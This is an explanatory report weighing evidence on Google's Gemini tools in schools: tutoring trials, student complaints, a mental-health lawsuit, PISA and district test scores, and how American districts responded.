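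Taken alone, meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show much more positive results. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, from December 2025, pooled 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average benefit of 0.609 standard deviations, more than twice Google's result in Sierra Leone. The effect on problem-solving was larger, at 0.745.

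An average like this depends on the tests used in each study. A study that lets students use the chatbot during the test will show a large benefit for the reason given in the invented example, and pooling it with better studies doesn't remove the error. Weak studies are common in this field. The papers that the Stanford team considered for its November update included 201 experiments and quasi-experiments, only 32 of which met its standards for rigour and relevance.

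The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, was more cautious in its *Digital Education Outlook* for 2026. According to Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD found that students often produce stronger work with AI, but that the gains tend to disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access. That fits the Turkish result better than the 0.609 figure. The stronger studies also haven't settled whether gains last, because the successful follow-up tests in Stanford's review came within about a week.

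### How close the trials come to ordinary use

The table compares the conditions in four of the trials with those of a student doing homework in Guided Learning.

| | Students | Time with AI | What adults did | Could students get direct answers from AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi | 13 to 15 | Up to an hour a week for seven weeks | Checked every message | Not unless the tutor allowed it |
| Sierra Leone | 13 and over | About 15 hours over eight weeks | Planned and led the lessons | Rarely, because accounts stayed in Guided Learning |
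| Turkey, tutor version | Grades 9 to 11 | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Wrote the solutions and supervised | Rarely, because staff blocked other sites |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Supervised | Yes |
| Homework in Guided Learning | Any age the school allows | No set limit | Often nothing | Yes, by leaving the mode |

The Sierra Leone trial is the most relevant evidence for teacher-led maths lessons. A school that can run its lessons the same way has some reason to expect a benefit, mainly for its stronger students. The Eedi trial is more relevant to tutoring services that employ people to supervise the AI. Both trials covered only maths, and the Eedi researchers warned that their result offers limited evidence for subjects such as history or literature, where a question may have no single right answer.

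The largest gap in the evidence is on younger students. Students of all ages can now use the Gemini tab, but neither of Google's two classroom trials included anyone under 13. In Sierra Leone, the researchers planned to move younger students to other classrooms during the Guided Learning sessions. Primary schools that turn on the tools have no evidence from trials of Guided Learning with children of that age.

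Meltzer (2026), in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*, reported in November that Guided Learning would become the default chatbot in Classroom. This change should bring lessons a little closer to the conditions in Sierra Leone, though a default restricts students less than a locked account does.

More results are on the way. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes a registered trial in science classes at junior schools in India. Eedi said it would run an American trial with the education company Imagine Learning in 2026. In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) covers an independent trial of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science that gives feedback on written exam answers.

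Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announced independent evaluations of several AI tools in American classrooms and promised to publish disappointing results as well as good ones. For a school deciding about homework, the most useful trial would give students ordinary accounts, then test them without AI at the end of the year.

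## Why did students say Google had gone too far?

Students said Google had gone too far because its AI answers made it easy to skip the thinking in their schoolwork, and some of them then did badly on tests. The Wall Street Journal reported their complaints in an investigation of American schools. Many of its cases involve the AI answers in Google Search, which students could get on school laptops even where the school had turned Gemini off. The complaints are therefore much more about Search than about the new tools in Classroom.

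### Where the phrase came from

The Journal's headline was "Google Pushed Gemini AI Into Schools—and Even Students Say It's Gone Too Far". *Google wpuścił Gemini do szkół. Nawet uczniowie mówią, że przesadził* (2026), by Maciej Gajewski, retold the story for Polish readers on the technology site Spider's Web on 2 October. In the English headline, "it" could mean Google or the whole spread of AI through schools. The Polish headline clearly means that Google overdid it, though it describes Google as letting Gemini into schools rather than pushing it.

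Neither headline quotes a student. The students Gajewski describes talk about their marks and their thinking, and the judgement of Google comes mostly from the journalists.

The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* (November 2025) had already asked whether an older Google AI tool, Google Lens, had gone too far. Lens lets people search with a picture or with what is on their screen. Some teachers said it had made rules against cheating impossible to enforce.

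The students had probably not tried the new Classroom tools when they said Google had gone too far, although the Polish article appeared a day after EdTech Magazine reported a Google launch. Education Week noted that only some school students had access to Gemini before August 2026, and that their access was limited. One of the Journal's main cases is a student who failed a final exam. American schools usually hold finals at the end of a term, so the student probably took the exam before the August expansion.

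### What students and teachers described

That student, from Pennsylvania, began by typing algebra problems into Google Search to finish homework faster, then did the same for other subjects, including a description of the parts of a volcano and several essays. The student had not had much trouble with maths before, but failed the final exam and later said that using AI had slowed their thinking. In tests without AI, the student struggled to work out the answers.

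A 15-year-old in Virginia regularly used AI Overviews and AI Mode on a school computer. Her results in geography and algebra fell sharply, then improved after she stopped relying on the AI, according to Spider's Web.

Neither student needed to open the Gemini chatbot. PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children* explained in July that a student who types a follow-up question to an AI Overview enters AI Mode. A student can therefore start with an ordinary search and end up talking to a chatbot without choosing to. The Journal's headline is still fair in naming Gemini, because Google's Gemini models produce the answers in Search.

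Common Sense Media found that three quarters of American children use AI when they look for information, Education Week reported in July. The organization advised elementary schools to keep students off Google Search altogether.

Teachers in Miami told the Journal that they had seen able students fail tests, and students give nearly identical readings of the same story. If 28 students read a story for themselves, some will misunderstand it and a few will notice something the teacher missed. When most of them hand in the same competent paragraph, the teacher has little to discuss with them and can't tell who has read the story.

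The Journal set these accounts beside scores from school districts and from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds.

### Conversations that ended in a crisis

The investigation also describes a student in Maryland whose long conversations with the AI ended in a crisis. This harm is different from failing an algebra exam, and tools that teach better wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

A lawsuit reported in November concerns a separate case in North Carolina. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student's Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes the claim that a 13-year-old used Gemini on a school laptop to talk about her mental health. According to the complaint, she exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many about anxiety, depression and suicide (*Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026, reprinted from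 Bloomberg).

*Штучний інтелект Google у американській школі спричинив кризу психічного здоров'я підлітка* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a teenager at an American school who often used AI Mode and whose conversations with it went on for months before the school told her parents. Her parents argue that Google kept adding AI to its school products without properly warning families or administrators.

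These are allegations in a new case. Even if the parents describe the messages accurately, the length of the conversations doesn't prove that they caused the crisis, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because she is already unwell. It is easier to establish how the AI replied. If the messages survive, a court can read what the girl wrote and check whether the answers directed her to help.

### What Google's own researchers had warned about

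The Journal also looked at what Google knew about the risks, including a report whose authors mostly worked at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, or at Google Research. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) examined how people might come to rely on AI and what could go wrong. It came out in April 2024, seven months before Google let schools turn on Gemini for teenagers.

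The passage closest to the students' complaints is in the final chapter, where the researchers wrote that people who rely too much on an assistant may have less need to develop skills or think critically. They thought this could make people less curious, less interested in new ideas and less sure of their own abilities. The Pennsylvania student's account fits the point about skills and critical thinking well.

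But the passage is about users in general and doesn't mention children or schools. It describes a possible effect that the researchers had not measured. They were even more tentative about whether people would come to prefer AI to human company, which could weaken social ties. They called that risk hypothetical and said such risks could not guide AI development on their own, though developers should take them seriously as a precaution.

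Gabriel and colleagues were more specific about emotional harm. They recommended that developers never design an assistant to make people emotionally dependent on it, and that developers apply this rule most strictly for groups such as children and lonely people. They also warned that an AI might handle conversations about mental health well most of the time but get one wrong at a bad moment, which could have grave consequences for someone in crisis with no other support. Common Sense Media's testers found much the same pattern in the school version of Gemini in January 2026.

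The researchers also suggested a "safe mode" that would stop the assistant from discussing high-risk topics, notices after long use, and continuous monitoring for harmful conversations. Yet the school version of Gemini still lacked topic blocks and useful alerts at the time of the January review. Google may have had practical reasons. For example, a block on mental health could also stop a student from finding a helpline. Still, the missing safeguards are harder to defend than the general risk, because Google's own staff had proposed remedies 21 months earlier.

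The researchers wrote that using a search engine is more like asking a question and getting an answer than having a conversation, so people are less likely to form a relationship with it. That now looks dated, because AI Mode has since added conversations to Google's search engine. The North Carolina lawsuit is partly about what can happen in those conversations.

The report also lists benefits for students, including customized quizzes, feedback on essays and memory aids. It suggests that a warm, friendly assistant could motivate students to learn, which is close to the "study buddy" manner Google later gave Guided Learning. The report shows that Google had described the main risks in writing before it gave children the tools, but not that Google's researchers opposed AI in schools.

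### How Google answers the criticism

Google responds in general terms to concerns about cheating and lost learning on its public policy website. It wants students to use AI as "a supervised platform for safe learning", with tools that support established teaching principles. It says teachers and administrators have "direct control over how, when, and where AI is used" and can turn the systems on and off in classrooms. Google is also exploring tools to help schools change their assessments, such as AI that would let them give oral exams to many more students.

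This is a better response for Classroom than for Search, where schools couldn't remove the AI answers and keep the ordinary results. A teacher in Virginia who wanted the 15-year-old to look up a country's exports couldn't turn off just the written answer. And a student doing algebra homework alone isn't using a supervised platform, even on a school-managed laptop.

Google gave a more specific answer to the North Carolina lawsuit. Its spokesman José Castañeda said the company was reviewing the claims, according to Сизов. He said Google had worked with health professionals and researchers on features that help young people find support. He added that Search has for years shown helpline details to people who may be in crisis, and that Google has built the same protections into its AI functions.

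A helpline notice appears only if the system detects that someone is in trouble. AI Overviews often failed to do so in Common Sense Media's July test, so the protection is far from reliable.

### The moment of effort, and other Polish views

Gajewski's article in Spider's Web adds an argument to the Journal's material. It opens with the days when teachers worried about students copying from Wikipedia, which now seem almost innocent. Gajewski argues that the trouble with AI lies in the effort it removes, not in the mistakes in its answers, because it is very good at sparing students the short, unpleasant stage when they have to think, analyse the problem or get it wrong a few times.

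If that is right, more accurate AI could make things worse, because the student would have even less reason to stop and check. A student copying from a Wikipedia article about volcanoes still had to find the right paragraph and decide what to leave out, and couldn't look up the answer to a specific algebra problem from that night's homework. AI Mode can answer that exact problem and show the working.

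Google accepts much of this argument, and built Guided Learning around the nearly identical idea of productive struggle. The disagreement is over whether students will choose to struggle when Search offers a finished answer on the same laptop. But effort isn't valuable in itself. A student who has been lost in a problem for 20 minutes may learn more from a clear explanation than from another 20 minutes of struggling.

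Parts of the retelling slightly overstate the evidence. One subheading says students admitted that AI made their brains lazy, but the Pennsylvania student said only that it had slowed their thinking. The article also says millions of students got generative AI practically overnight, but Google opened Gemini to school accounts in stages. That description is fairer for Search, where AI answers appeared without students choosing them.

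Other Polish coverage in November also focused on American disputes. Geekweek Interia's *Rodzice 13-latki idą do sądu* (2026) reported on the North Carolina lawsuit and quoted a description of the girl's conversations as a "life-threatening obsession". PC Format's *„Hej Google, niezła próba. Nie chcemy twojego Gemini”* (2026) covered Chicago's refusal to accept Google's terms for Search. Its headline translates roughly as "Hey Google, nice try. We don't want your Gemini."

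Articles for Polish families and schools were more practical. In August, Benchmark.pl's *Najlepsze narzędzia AI dla ucznia, czyli ogarniamy sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) recommended AI tools to pupils, arguing that nobody can pretend any longer that AI isn't in education. naTemat.pl's *Szkoły nie są bezradne wobec AI. 3 sposoby na weryfikację "samodzielności"* argued that AI detectors can't give teachers certainty and suggested other ways to check that pupils' work is their own. Checking is much the same problem for a Polish teacher whether the pupil used Google, ChatGPT or something else.

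### How much weight the testimony can bear

Of the two stories, the Virginia student's is better evidence about AI's effect on marks, because her marks fell when she relied on AI and rose when she stopped. If the cause had been a harder course, for example, her marks would have been less likely to recover just when she stopped. But a student who stops using AI after a shock probably also studies more, and very bad results tend to be followed by more normal ones whatever the student changes.

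Individual cases can't show how common the problem is. Suppose that 54% of 1,000 teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, and that 10% of the whole group see their maths marks drop sharply in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI. About 54 students would then have used AI and seen their marks drop. Even if AI had done no harm, a reporter could fill a long article with their stories and leave out the other 486 users, whose marks held up.

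Students' own accounts can also miss harm. In the Turkish experiment, students with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. The Pennsylvania student found out by failing an exam that didn't allow AI. A student with the same habit whose marks come mostly from homework might never notice.

The Miami teachers saw many more students, and a set of nearly identical essays is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a teacher can't tell from an essay what was on the student's screen. The students could have used any chatbot, or all read the same study guide. This matters for the charge against Google in particular, because removing its AI from school laptops wouldn't stop students from writing essays with ChatGPT on their phones.

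Google is also an obvious target because its operating system ran on 58% of the machines shipped to K-12 schools last year, compared with 22% for Microsoft, according to Futuresource Consulting figures in Сизов's report. Students and parents may reasonably expect more of an AI tool that comes on a laptop the school told them to use than of one they found for themselves.

### What students say in surveys

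Surveys suggest that many other students share the worries of those in the Journal's story, though most students still use AI. The research organization RAND surveyed 1,214 students from middle school to college in December 2025, according to MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* (2026). eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reported that the share using AI for homework had risen from 48% in May to 62% in December. The table shows how many thought that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. The figures by school level come from Education Week.

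| | February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 48% | 68% |
| High school | 55% | 65% |
| All students, including college | 54% | 67% |

The youngest students changed their minds the most. The 13-point rise across all students is too large to attribute to chance in a survey of this size.

News reports worded the finding differently. Education Week wrote that students feared for "their critical thinking skills", while MeriTalk wrote that students agreed with a general statement that more AI use does harm. A student can believe AI is bad for students and still think they use it sensibly themselves, so the 67% doesn't show that two thirds of students reported damage to their own thinking.

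If 62% of students use AI for homework and 67% think it harms critical thinking, at least 29% must do both. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that older students use AI more and are more likely to think their teachers are checking for it.

The closest thing to a defence of AI in the surveys is students' reasons for using it. RAND's Heather Schwartz told eSchool News that students were "clearly embracing AI as a learning tool" but were conflicted about its effects. They used it to look up answers, but also to get explanations, brainstorm and revise their writing. A student who asks why a minus sign changed and one who asks for the whole solution both count as using AI for homework, but they probably learn very different amounts.

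The Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The figure was 26% in 2024, but Pew asked only about ChatGPT that year, so part of the increase may come from the broader question. Prothero (2026) answered the title question of *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?* with "Well, Not Quite (If You Ask Them)". The caveat in brackets is sensible, since students have reasons not to admit to cheating, even in a survey.

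Young people's excitement about AI in general has also faded, falling 14% among Gen Z in a year, according to a 2026 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation that Stanford cites. Some of that decline has little to do with school. Nearly half of those with jobs thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits.

The RAND survey took place eight months before Google opened the Gemini tab to younger students, so its findings can't be a reaction to the new Classroom tools. Common Sense Media published a more recent survey, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), on 18 August, eight days after the expansion began. It reported that American teenagers knew AI could threaten their learning but rarely received guidelines for using it safely.

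## Has AI use lowered test scores?

AI use may have added to the recent fall in reading scores, but it probably isn't the main cause. About half of the past decade's fall in wealthy countries came before the public had AI chatbots, and reading scores fell less than average in the countries where students use them most for writing. Critics of Google's tools cite results from the international PISA test and from yearly tests in American school districts.

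### How PISA works

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests how well 15-year-olds can use what they know in reading, maths and science. Mathias Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, compared it to an opinion poll, because it tests a carefully chosen sample of students in each country. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, and the OECD published the results on 8 September 2026.

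The average PISA reading score in OECD countries fell 14 points, from about 477 in 2022 to 463 in 2025. These are points on a scale, not percentages. Andreas Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, so the fall equals a little over two thirds of a year.

The OECD published the changes since 2015, 2018 and 2022. Subtracting one from another gives the approximate fall in each period.

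| Period | Change in average reading score, OECD countries | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −3 points | −1.0 |
| 2018 to 2022 | −11 points | −2.8 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −14 points | −4.7 |

Chatbots reached the public in late 2022, so they can't explain the declines in the first two rows. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) traces the decline back further, to a peak in 2012. But reading scores fell fastest in the last three years, so AI could have made the decline worse.

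### Scores by type of AI use

The 2025 round asked students how often they used AI chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork. Across OECD countries, 46% said they used them at least weekly "to help me learn", and 14% said they had never or almost never used them for any of the four. The questions covered all chatbots, so the answers can't show Gemini's effect.

The main results come from the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report. The figures for daily drafting come from The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

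| How students used AI | Science score compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| To summarise texts, research a topic or draft writing | About 20 points lower on average |
| To draft writing every day or almost every day | 28 points lower (481 against 509), adjusted for family background |
| To help them learn, once or twice a week | About the same |
| To help them learn, almost daily or at most twice a month | Lower |
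| To help them learn at least weekly, with lessons on judging AI's answers | Slightly higher |

Students who regularly used AI for drafting scored 36 points lower than their classmates in New Zealand and 29 points lower in Canada, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao.

Some reactions to the results went beyond what the data support. The browser title of Hong's *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (2026) is "AI is hurting student test scores", although the headline on the page is more careful. Teachers' unions made a similar claim in Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), which lists excessive AI use among the causes of the decline.

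The OECD has avoided saying that AI caused the fall. *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), a short OECD post introducing a video, says only that technology "may be influencing learning behaviours". The post also states that higher-performing students tend to be those who don't use AI. This simplifies the chapter's results, in which weekly users who wanted help with learning did about as well as non-users.

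Schleicher warned that the gap between users and non-users might exist because struggling students rely on AI more. He still criticized how quickly schools had adopted it, comparing this to giving millions of children a new vaccine without rigorous trials. In his foreword for the OECD, he argued that technology helps when it supports students' "productive cognitive struggle" and does harm when it lets them avoid it. Google makes much the same argument for Guided Learning.

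### What family background can explain

Students with AI lessons have a small advantage, which family background may explain. The OECD asked students whether their teachers had set tasks that involved judging the quality of information from AI. About six in ten said yes, but students from poorer families were less likely to. After adjusting for the backgrounds of students and schools, researchers found no link on average between these tasks and science scores.

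A student who learns in these lessons to check a chatbot's claim about photosynthesis against a textbook has gained a useful habit, whether or not it raises a PISA score. But the result only weakly supports the idea that training alone will lead students who use AI to get better marks.

Differences in family income can't explain the main gap, in which students who don't use AI for schoolwork score higher than frequent users. Non-users tend to come from poorer homes and frequent users from richer ones, and students from poorer homes usually score lower.

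A better explanation for at least part of the gap is that weaker students turn to AI more, regardless of their parents' income. One result supports the view that users differ in other ways. For summarising and research, students who used AI between once a month and twice a week scored higher than those who used it once or twice a year. Two chatbot summaries a year can hardly lower a science score, so something else must explain most of the occasional users' low results.

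### A 20-point gap without any harm from AI

In this invented example, half of 1,000 students would score 530 in science and the other half 430, whether or not they used AI. The weaker students find their homework harder, so 60% of them use a chatbot, compared with 40% of the stronger ones.

| | Students scoring 530 | Students scoring 430 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 200 | 300 | 470 |
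| Don't use AI | 300 | 200 | 490 |

The users score 20 points lower on average, the same gap that PISA found for specific tasks. Yet every student in the example would get the same score without the chatbots. Adjusting for family income wouldn't shrink the gap if the mix of stronger and weaker students were the same in rich and poor families.

Comparing students who started at the same level would remove the gap in this example. PISA can't make that comparison because it tests each student only once. The same problem could hide harm. In Thailand and Macao, for instance, AI users might score higher because stronger students took up the tools first, even if the tools didn't help them.

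### New York City, Boston and Denver

Critics have also cited 2026 results from these three cities. American districts usually report the percentage of students who reach a state standard. If many students score close to the pass mark, a small change in the test or its scoring can change that percentage a lot in a single year.

The table uses official figures from New York City Public Schools (2026) and from a letter to families by Denver's superintendent, Alex Marrero. The background for Boston is the 2025 Massachusetts results, as republished by Granby Public Schools, another district in the state.

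| Place and year | Subject and students | Reached the standard | Change from the year before, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2026 | English, grades 3–8 | 50.3% | −6.0 | New York City Public Schools |
| New York City, 2026 | Maths, grades 3–8 | 57.0% | +0.1 | New York City Public Schools |
| Denver, 2026 | Maths, grades 3–8 | 35% | +2 | Marrero |
| Denver, 2026 | Reading and writing, PSAT and SAT | 55% | +1 | Marrero |
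| Denver, 2026 | Maths, PSAT and SAT | 36% | +3 | Marrero |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | English, grades 3–8 | 42% | +3 | Granby Public Schools |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | English, grade 10 | 51% | −6 | Granby Public Schools |

Students took the 2026 tests in the spring, before Gemini in Classroom expanded in August. By then, teenagers in districts that allowed the Gemini chatbot could have been using it for more than a year, but children under 13 could have been using it for less than a full school year.

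New York City's English results fell in 2026, but they had risen by 7.2 points in 2025 (New York City Department of Education, 2025) and are still slightly above the 49.1% of 2024. AI use was spreading throughout those two years, so anyone who blames it for the fall also has to explain why results improved in 2025.

AI use explains the results by grade even less well. English proficiency fell by 13.8 points in grade 3 and 13.1 in grade 5, but by only 0.4 in grade 8, whose students are old enough to have had access to Gemini for longer. Scores on the city's literacy screeners, which are separate reading checks, rose in the same year.

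The test itself is a more likely cause. New York City Public Schools noted that scores fell in districts across the state, regardless of their students, resources or teaching methods. EdTrust-New York (2026), an education advocacy group, questioned the accuracy of the 2025 gains and called for an independent audit of the state's English tests. If the 2025 test inflated scores, much of the 2026 fall would be a correction.

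A New Yorker article from April 2026, quoted in beSpacific's *What Will It Take to Get A.I. Out of Schools?*, described kindergartners in New York classrooms talking to Amira, an AI reading tutor. In Boston, sixth graders used chatbots running on ChatGPT and Claude to prepare for the 2026 state tests. Neither example involves Gemini, so a fall in Boston's scores would not be evidence against Google's tools in particular.

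Scores in Boston's high schools are also hard to compare over time because Massachusetts voters ended the rule that students had to pass the state test to graduate in November 2024. Students who no longer need to pass may try less hard. The tenth graders of 2025 were the first to take the test without that pressure, according to New England Public Media (2025), and their scores fell while those of younger students rose. A state official told CBS News there was "some evidence" that the vote had affected the results.

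Most of Denver's results improved, so it is a poor example of falling scores. Chalkbeat's *Colorado’s 2026 CMAS scores* (2026) reported gains there in literacy and maths, except for literacy in grades 6 and 8. Literacy scores in those grades also fell across Colorado. The state's education commissioner suggested that schools had focused on teaching young children to read and given middle schoolers less help with reading.

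Some of Colorado's other results were weaker. Science scores fell statewide in the three grades tested, and eleventh graders did slightly worse on the SAT. But Chalkbeat's *Colorado’s PSAT and SAT 2026 scores* (2026) shows that eleventh graders still scored higher than those in 2024, and that ninth and tenth graders improved. State officials warned that low participation made the SAT results harder to interpret, according to KUNC's *New preliminary state test scores hold promising signs in math* (2026).

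### What the scores would look like if AI were a main cause

If AI use lowered test scores, they should have begun to fall, or fallen faster, once students started using chatbots. Reading scores did fall faster after 2022. In the United States, 13% of teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and twice as many did a year later, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. But Schleicher reported that falls in an earlier test, taken mainly by children aged 9 and 10 in 2016 and 2021, had foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA reading. Many students were therefore probably behind before they had chatbots.

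In ten of the countries and economies in PISA, more than 40% of students used AI at least weekly to draft written work. Nine of these have reading scores for both 2022 and 2025, and all nine did better than the OECD's average change of −14 points. Scores rose in five of them, including Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and fell by 8 points in Singapore. These places differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that AI helped, but if AI use had a strong harmful effect, they should have done worse than average.

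If AI use lowered reading scores, it should have lowered maths scores too, because a chatbot can solve an equation as easily as it can write an essay. Across the OECD, maths scores have fallen by 9 points since 2022, while science scores were broadly stable. American students' reading scores fell by 14 points, but Sawchuk (2026) reported in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* that their maths and science scores were flat. AI could still have harmed reading more, especially if students used it to summarise long texts they would once have read themselves.

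The best evidence that AI has had some effect on test scores comes from richer students. Reading scores fell most among the most advantaged quarter of students between 2018 and 2025, and these students also use AI more often. That period is only a loose match for AI use because it begins four years before ChatGPT was released. But according to the OECD (2026), the gap in science scores between advantaged and disadvantaged students also narrowed between 2022 and 2025, mainly because advantaged students did worse. One would expect this if AI were lowering the scores of the students who used it most.

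Students also spent 11% less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022. AI may have helped them finish faster without learning as much, though teachers may also have assigned less of it.

Other explanations are also incomplete. The share of students skipping whole days of school has risen by only 0.6 percentage points since 2018. Phones are a more plausible cause, since 28% of students said devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons, and more students now spend over an hour a day on social networks. But reading trends were no better in countries that expanded phone bans after 2022. Students also reported making less effort on the PISA test, which could lower scores even if they read as well as before.

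The controlled experiments show that an ordinary chatbot can make students do worse on exams, so AI use could plausibly affect national scores. To test whether Gemini does, researchers could compare districts that turned it on with similar districts that kept it off. In Colorado, literacy results rose in 88 districts and fell in 96, and researchers could check how those changes relate to each district's Gemini settings. Students in districts without Gemini could still use ChatGPT at home, so the comparison would measure the added effect of Gemini at school. States also have many students' scores from earlier years, so researchers could compare students who started at the same level, which PISA data don't allow.

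## How did schools and teachers respond to AI for students?

American schools were divided. Miami-Dade had already given Gemini to its high school students, and Utah offered it to every public school in the state. New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest districts, stopped most of their students from using generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) for the 2026–27 school year. Both restricted every company's AI, not just Gemini.

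### How much warning schools had

Google announced on 25 June that it would open the Gemini tab to younger students, and did so 46 days later. It argues that this gave schools time to prepare, but many American schools were on holiday for most of that period, and administrators got the detailed notice only six days before the change. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that staff normally have time to evaluate a new feature before students get it. Districts had to decide almost immediately whether to block this one.

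The districts affected had already decided to allow Gemini or Gemini Notebook, but as a separate app, not as a tab beside the homework.

Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned about the expansion from a news story. Ohio had just begun requiring every district to have a policy on when teachers and students may use AI. Martin said Gemini was off at Plymouth because teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it". Yet Education Week's photographs from 28 August show social studies teacher Simon Sharick teaching students to write prompts in the Gemini app, which they were using for the first time. The school seems to have kept Gemini off for general use but introduced it in a supervised lesson.

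Martin taught it because nearly all his students could already use Gemini on their phones. "It's not who has AI," he said. "It's who is learning to use AI."

Cumberland County in North Carolina trained principals, counsellors and teachers in AI over the summer. Shameka Joyner, a principal there, thought schools should consider a student's academic skills as well as age when deciding who gets Gemini. Google's group settings allow this, but someone has to assess each student first.

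### Why Miami-Dade chose Gemini

Miami-Dade, the third-largest American school district, blocked chatbots in 2023 over fears of cheating and misinformation. By May 2025 it was introducing Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, the largest programme of its kind in the country at the time, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025), first published by the New York Times.

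The district's staff spent months comparing nearly a dozen AI tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness. Some staff members posed as teenagers and tried to provoke racist, violent or sexual answers. Daniel Mateo, who designed the programme, said the district chose Gemini partly because Google wouldn't train its models on what students typed. He showed nearly 400 principals that the student version, when asked for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, offered help with the structure instead.

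School leaders said they adopted AI partly so that students would learn to question it before encountering it at work. Mateo also hoped it could help a student stuck on calculus late at night. Jorge Bulnes, principal of Southwest Miami Senior High, said many teenagers were using chatbots anyway and schools had an obligation to guide them.

Two lessons at Bulnes's school show what teachers liked. Tracy Lowd's class studied President Kennedy's speeches, then asked Gemini to answer as Kennedy and judged how accurate its answers were. The task was a good use of a chatbot because students needed to know the speeches to do it. Maria Chirino had her tenth graders write a paragraph on fate and free will and ask Gemini for feedback. She had expected students to have the AI write the paragraph, but when she tried the exercise with an older class, they liked being able to revise immediately instead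 of waiting a day or two.

Gemini gave one tenth grader full marks and identified no major errors. That assessment may have been right, but it gave her little to revise. Chirino still marked the paragraphs herself and planned to review Gemini's assessments.

The Miami-Dade school district chose its AI tool carefully but was less prepared to roll it out. By May 2025, it had trained more than 1,000 educators, but it has 17,000 teachers. In August 2025, after the rollout had begun, the school board ordered guidelines for using AI, according to the Miami Herald's *AI in schools* (2025). The guidelines were to include a tiered framework that tells students how much AI, if any, they may use on an assignment. The board also asked for consistent penalties for misuse.

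### What has become of the Miami programme

Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) continued to expand its programme in February 2026, announcing free SAT practice tests in Gemini for all its high school students. The superintendent, Jose Dotres, presented this as a matter of fairness, since families elsewhere pay for tutoring. In the announcement, the district didn't say how many students were using Gemini or whether their work had improved. Some Miami teachers later told the Wall Street Journal that they had seen able students fail tests.

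The programme will soon need parents' permission. In September 2026, Florida's Board of Education approved new rules on AI in schools (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). The Florida Department of Education's *6A-1.0957 Internet Safety Policy* gives districts until 1 July 2027 to adopt policies that require parents to opt their children in to any generative AI tool that students use directly. Students whose parents don't agree must get a comparable alternative without AI. If the parents of five students in a class of 28 never return the form, the teacher has to offer two versions of the activity.

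This gives Florida parents a choice that Google's own settings don't. Other parts of the rule could affect how Gemini works there:

- AI tools must keep records of students' interactions for at least 30 days. A school that turns off Gemini's conversation history, leaving only Google's 72-hour copy, would probably break this rule.
- Districts can't use AI with human-like features meant to keep a student interacting, so they may have to ask whether Guided Learning's "study buddy" manner counts.
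- Districts must review whether each tool improves learning, but they can approve one that has no independent evaluation.

### Utah's offer to every district

Utah began offering Gemini for Education to its public schools in the 2026–27 school year. The Utah State Board of Education's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* says the offer covers about 680,000 students and 28,000 educators and is meant to personalize teaching and prepare students for work. Each district can decline the offer. Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools* also mentions free training for staff and students.

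The 680,000 figure is the number of students who could get Gemini, not the number using it. It includes children from kindergarten to grade 3, although a new Utah law bans classroom screens for them except in computer science lessons and tests, according to Scientific American. Although Utah welcomed Gemini, it also banned schools from using AI to grade work or make major decisions about students, as Klein (2026) noted in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

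### The restrictions in three large districts

| | New York City | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 2 September | 2 September | Week of 17 August |
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000, from age 2 to grade 8 | About 378,000, in all grades | High school students |
| What they can't use | Any software in which students use generative AI | Generative AI on district devices | The Gemini chatbot in their school accounts |
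| How long | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| What remains possible | Tools needed for disability or learning English | AI on personal devices and accounts | Gemini at individual schools, if the district agrees |
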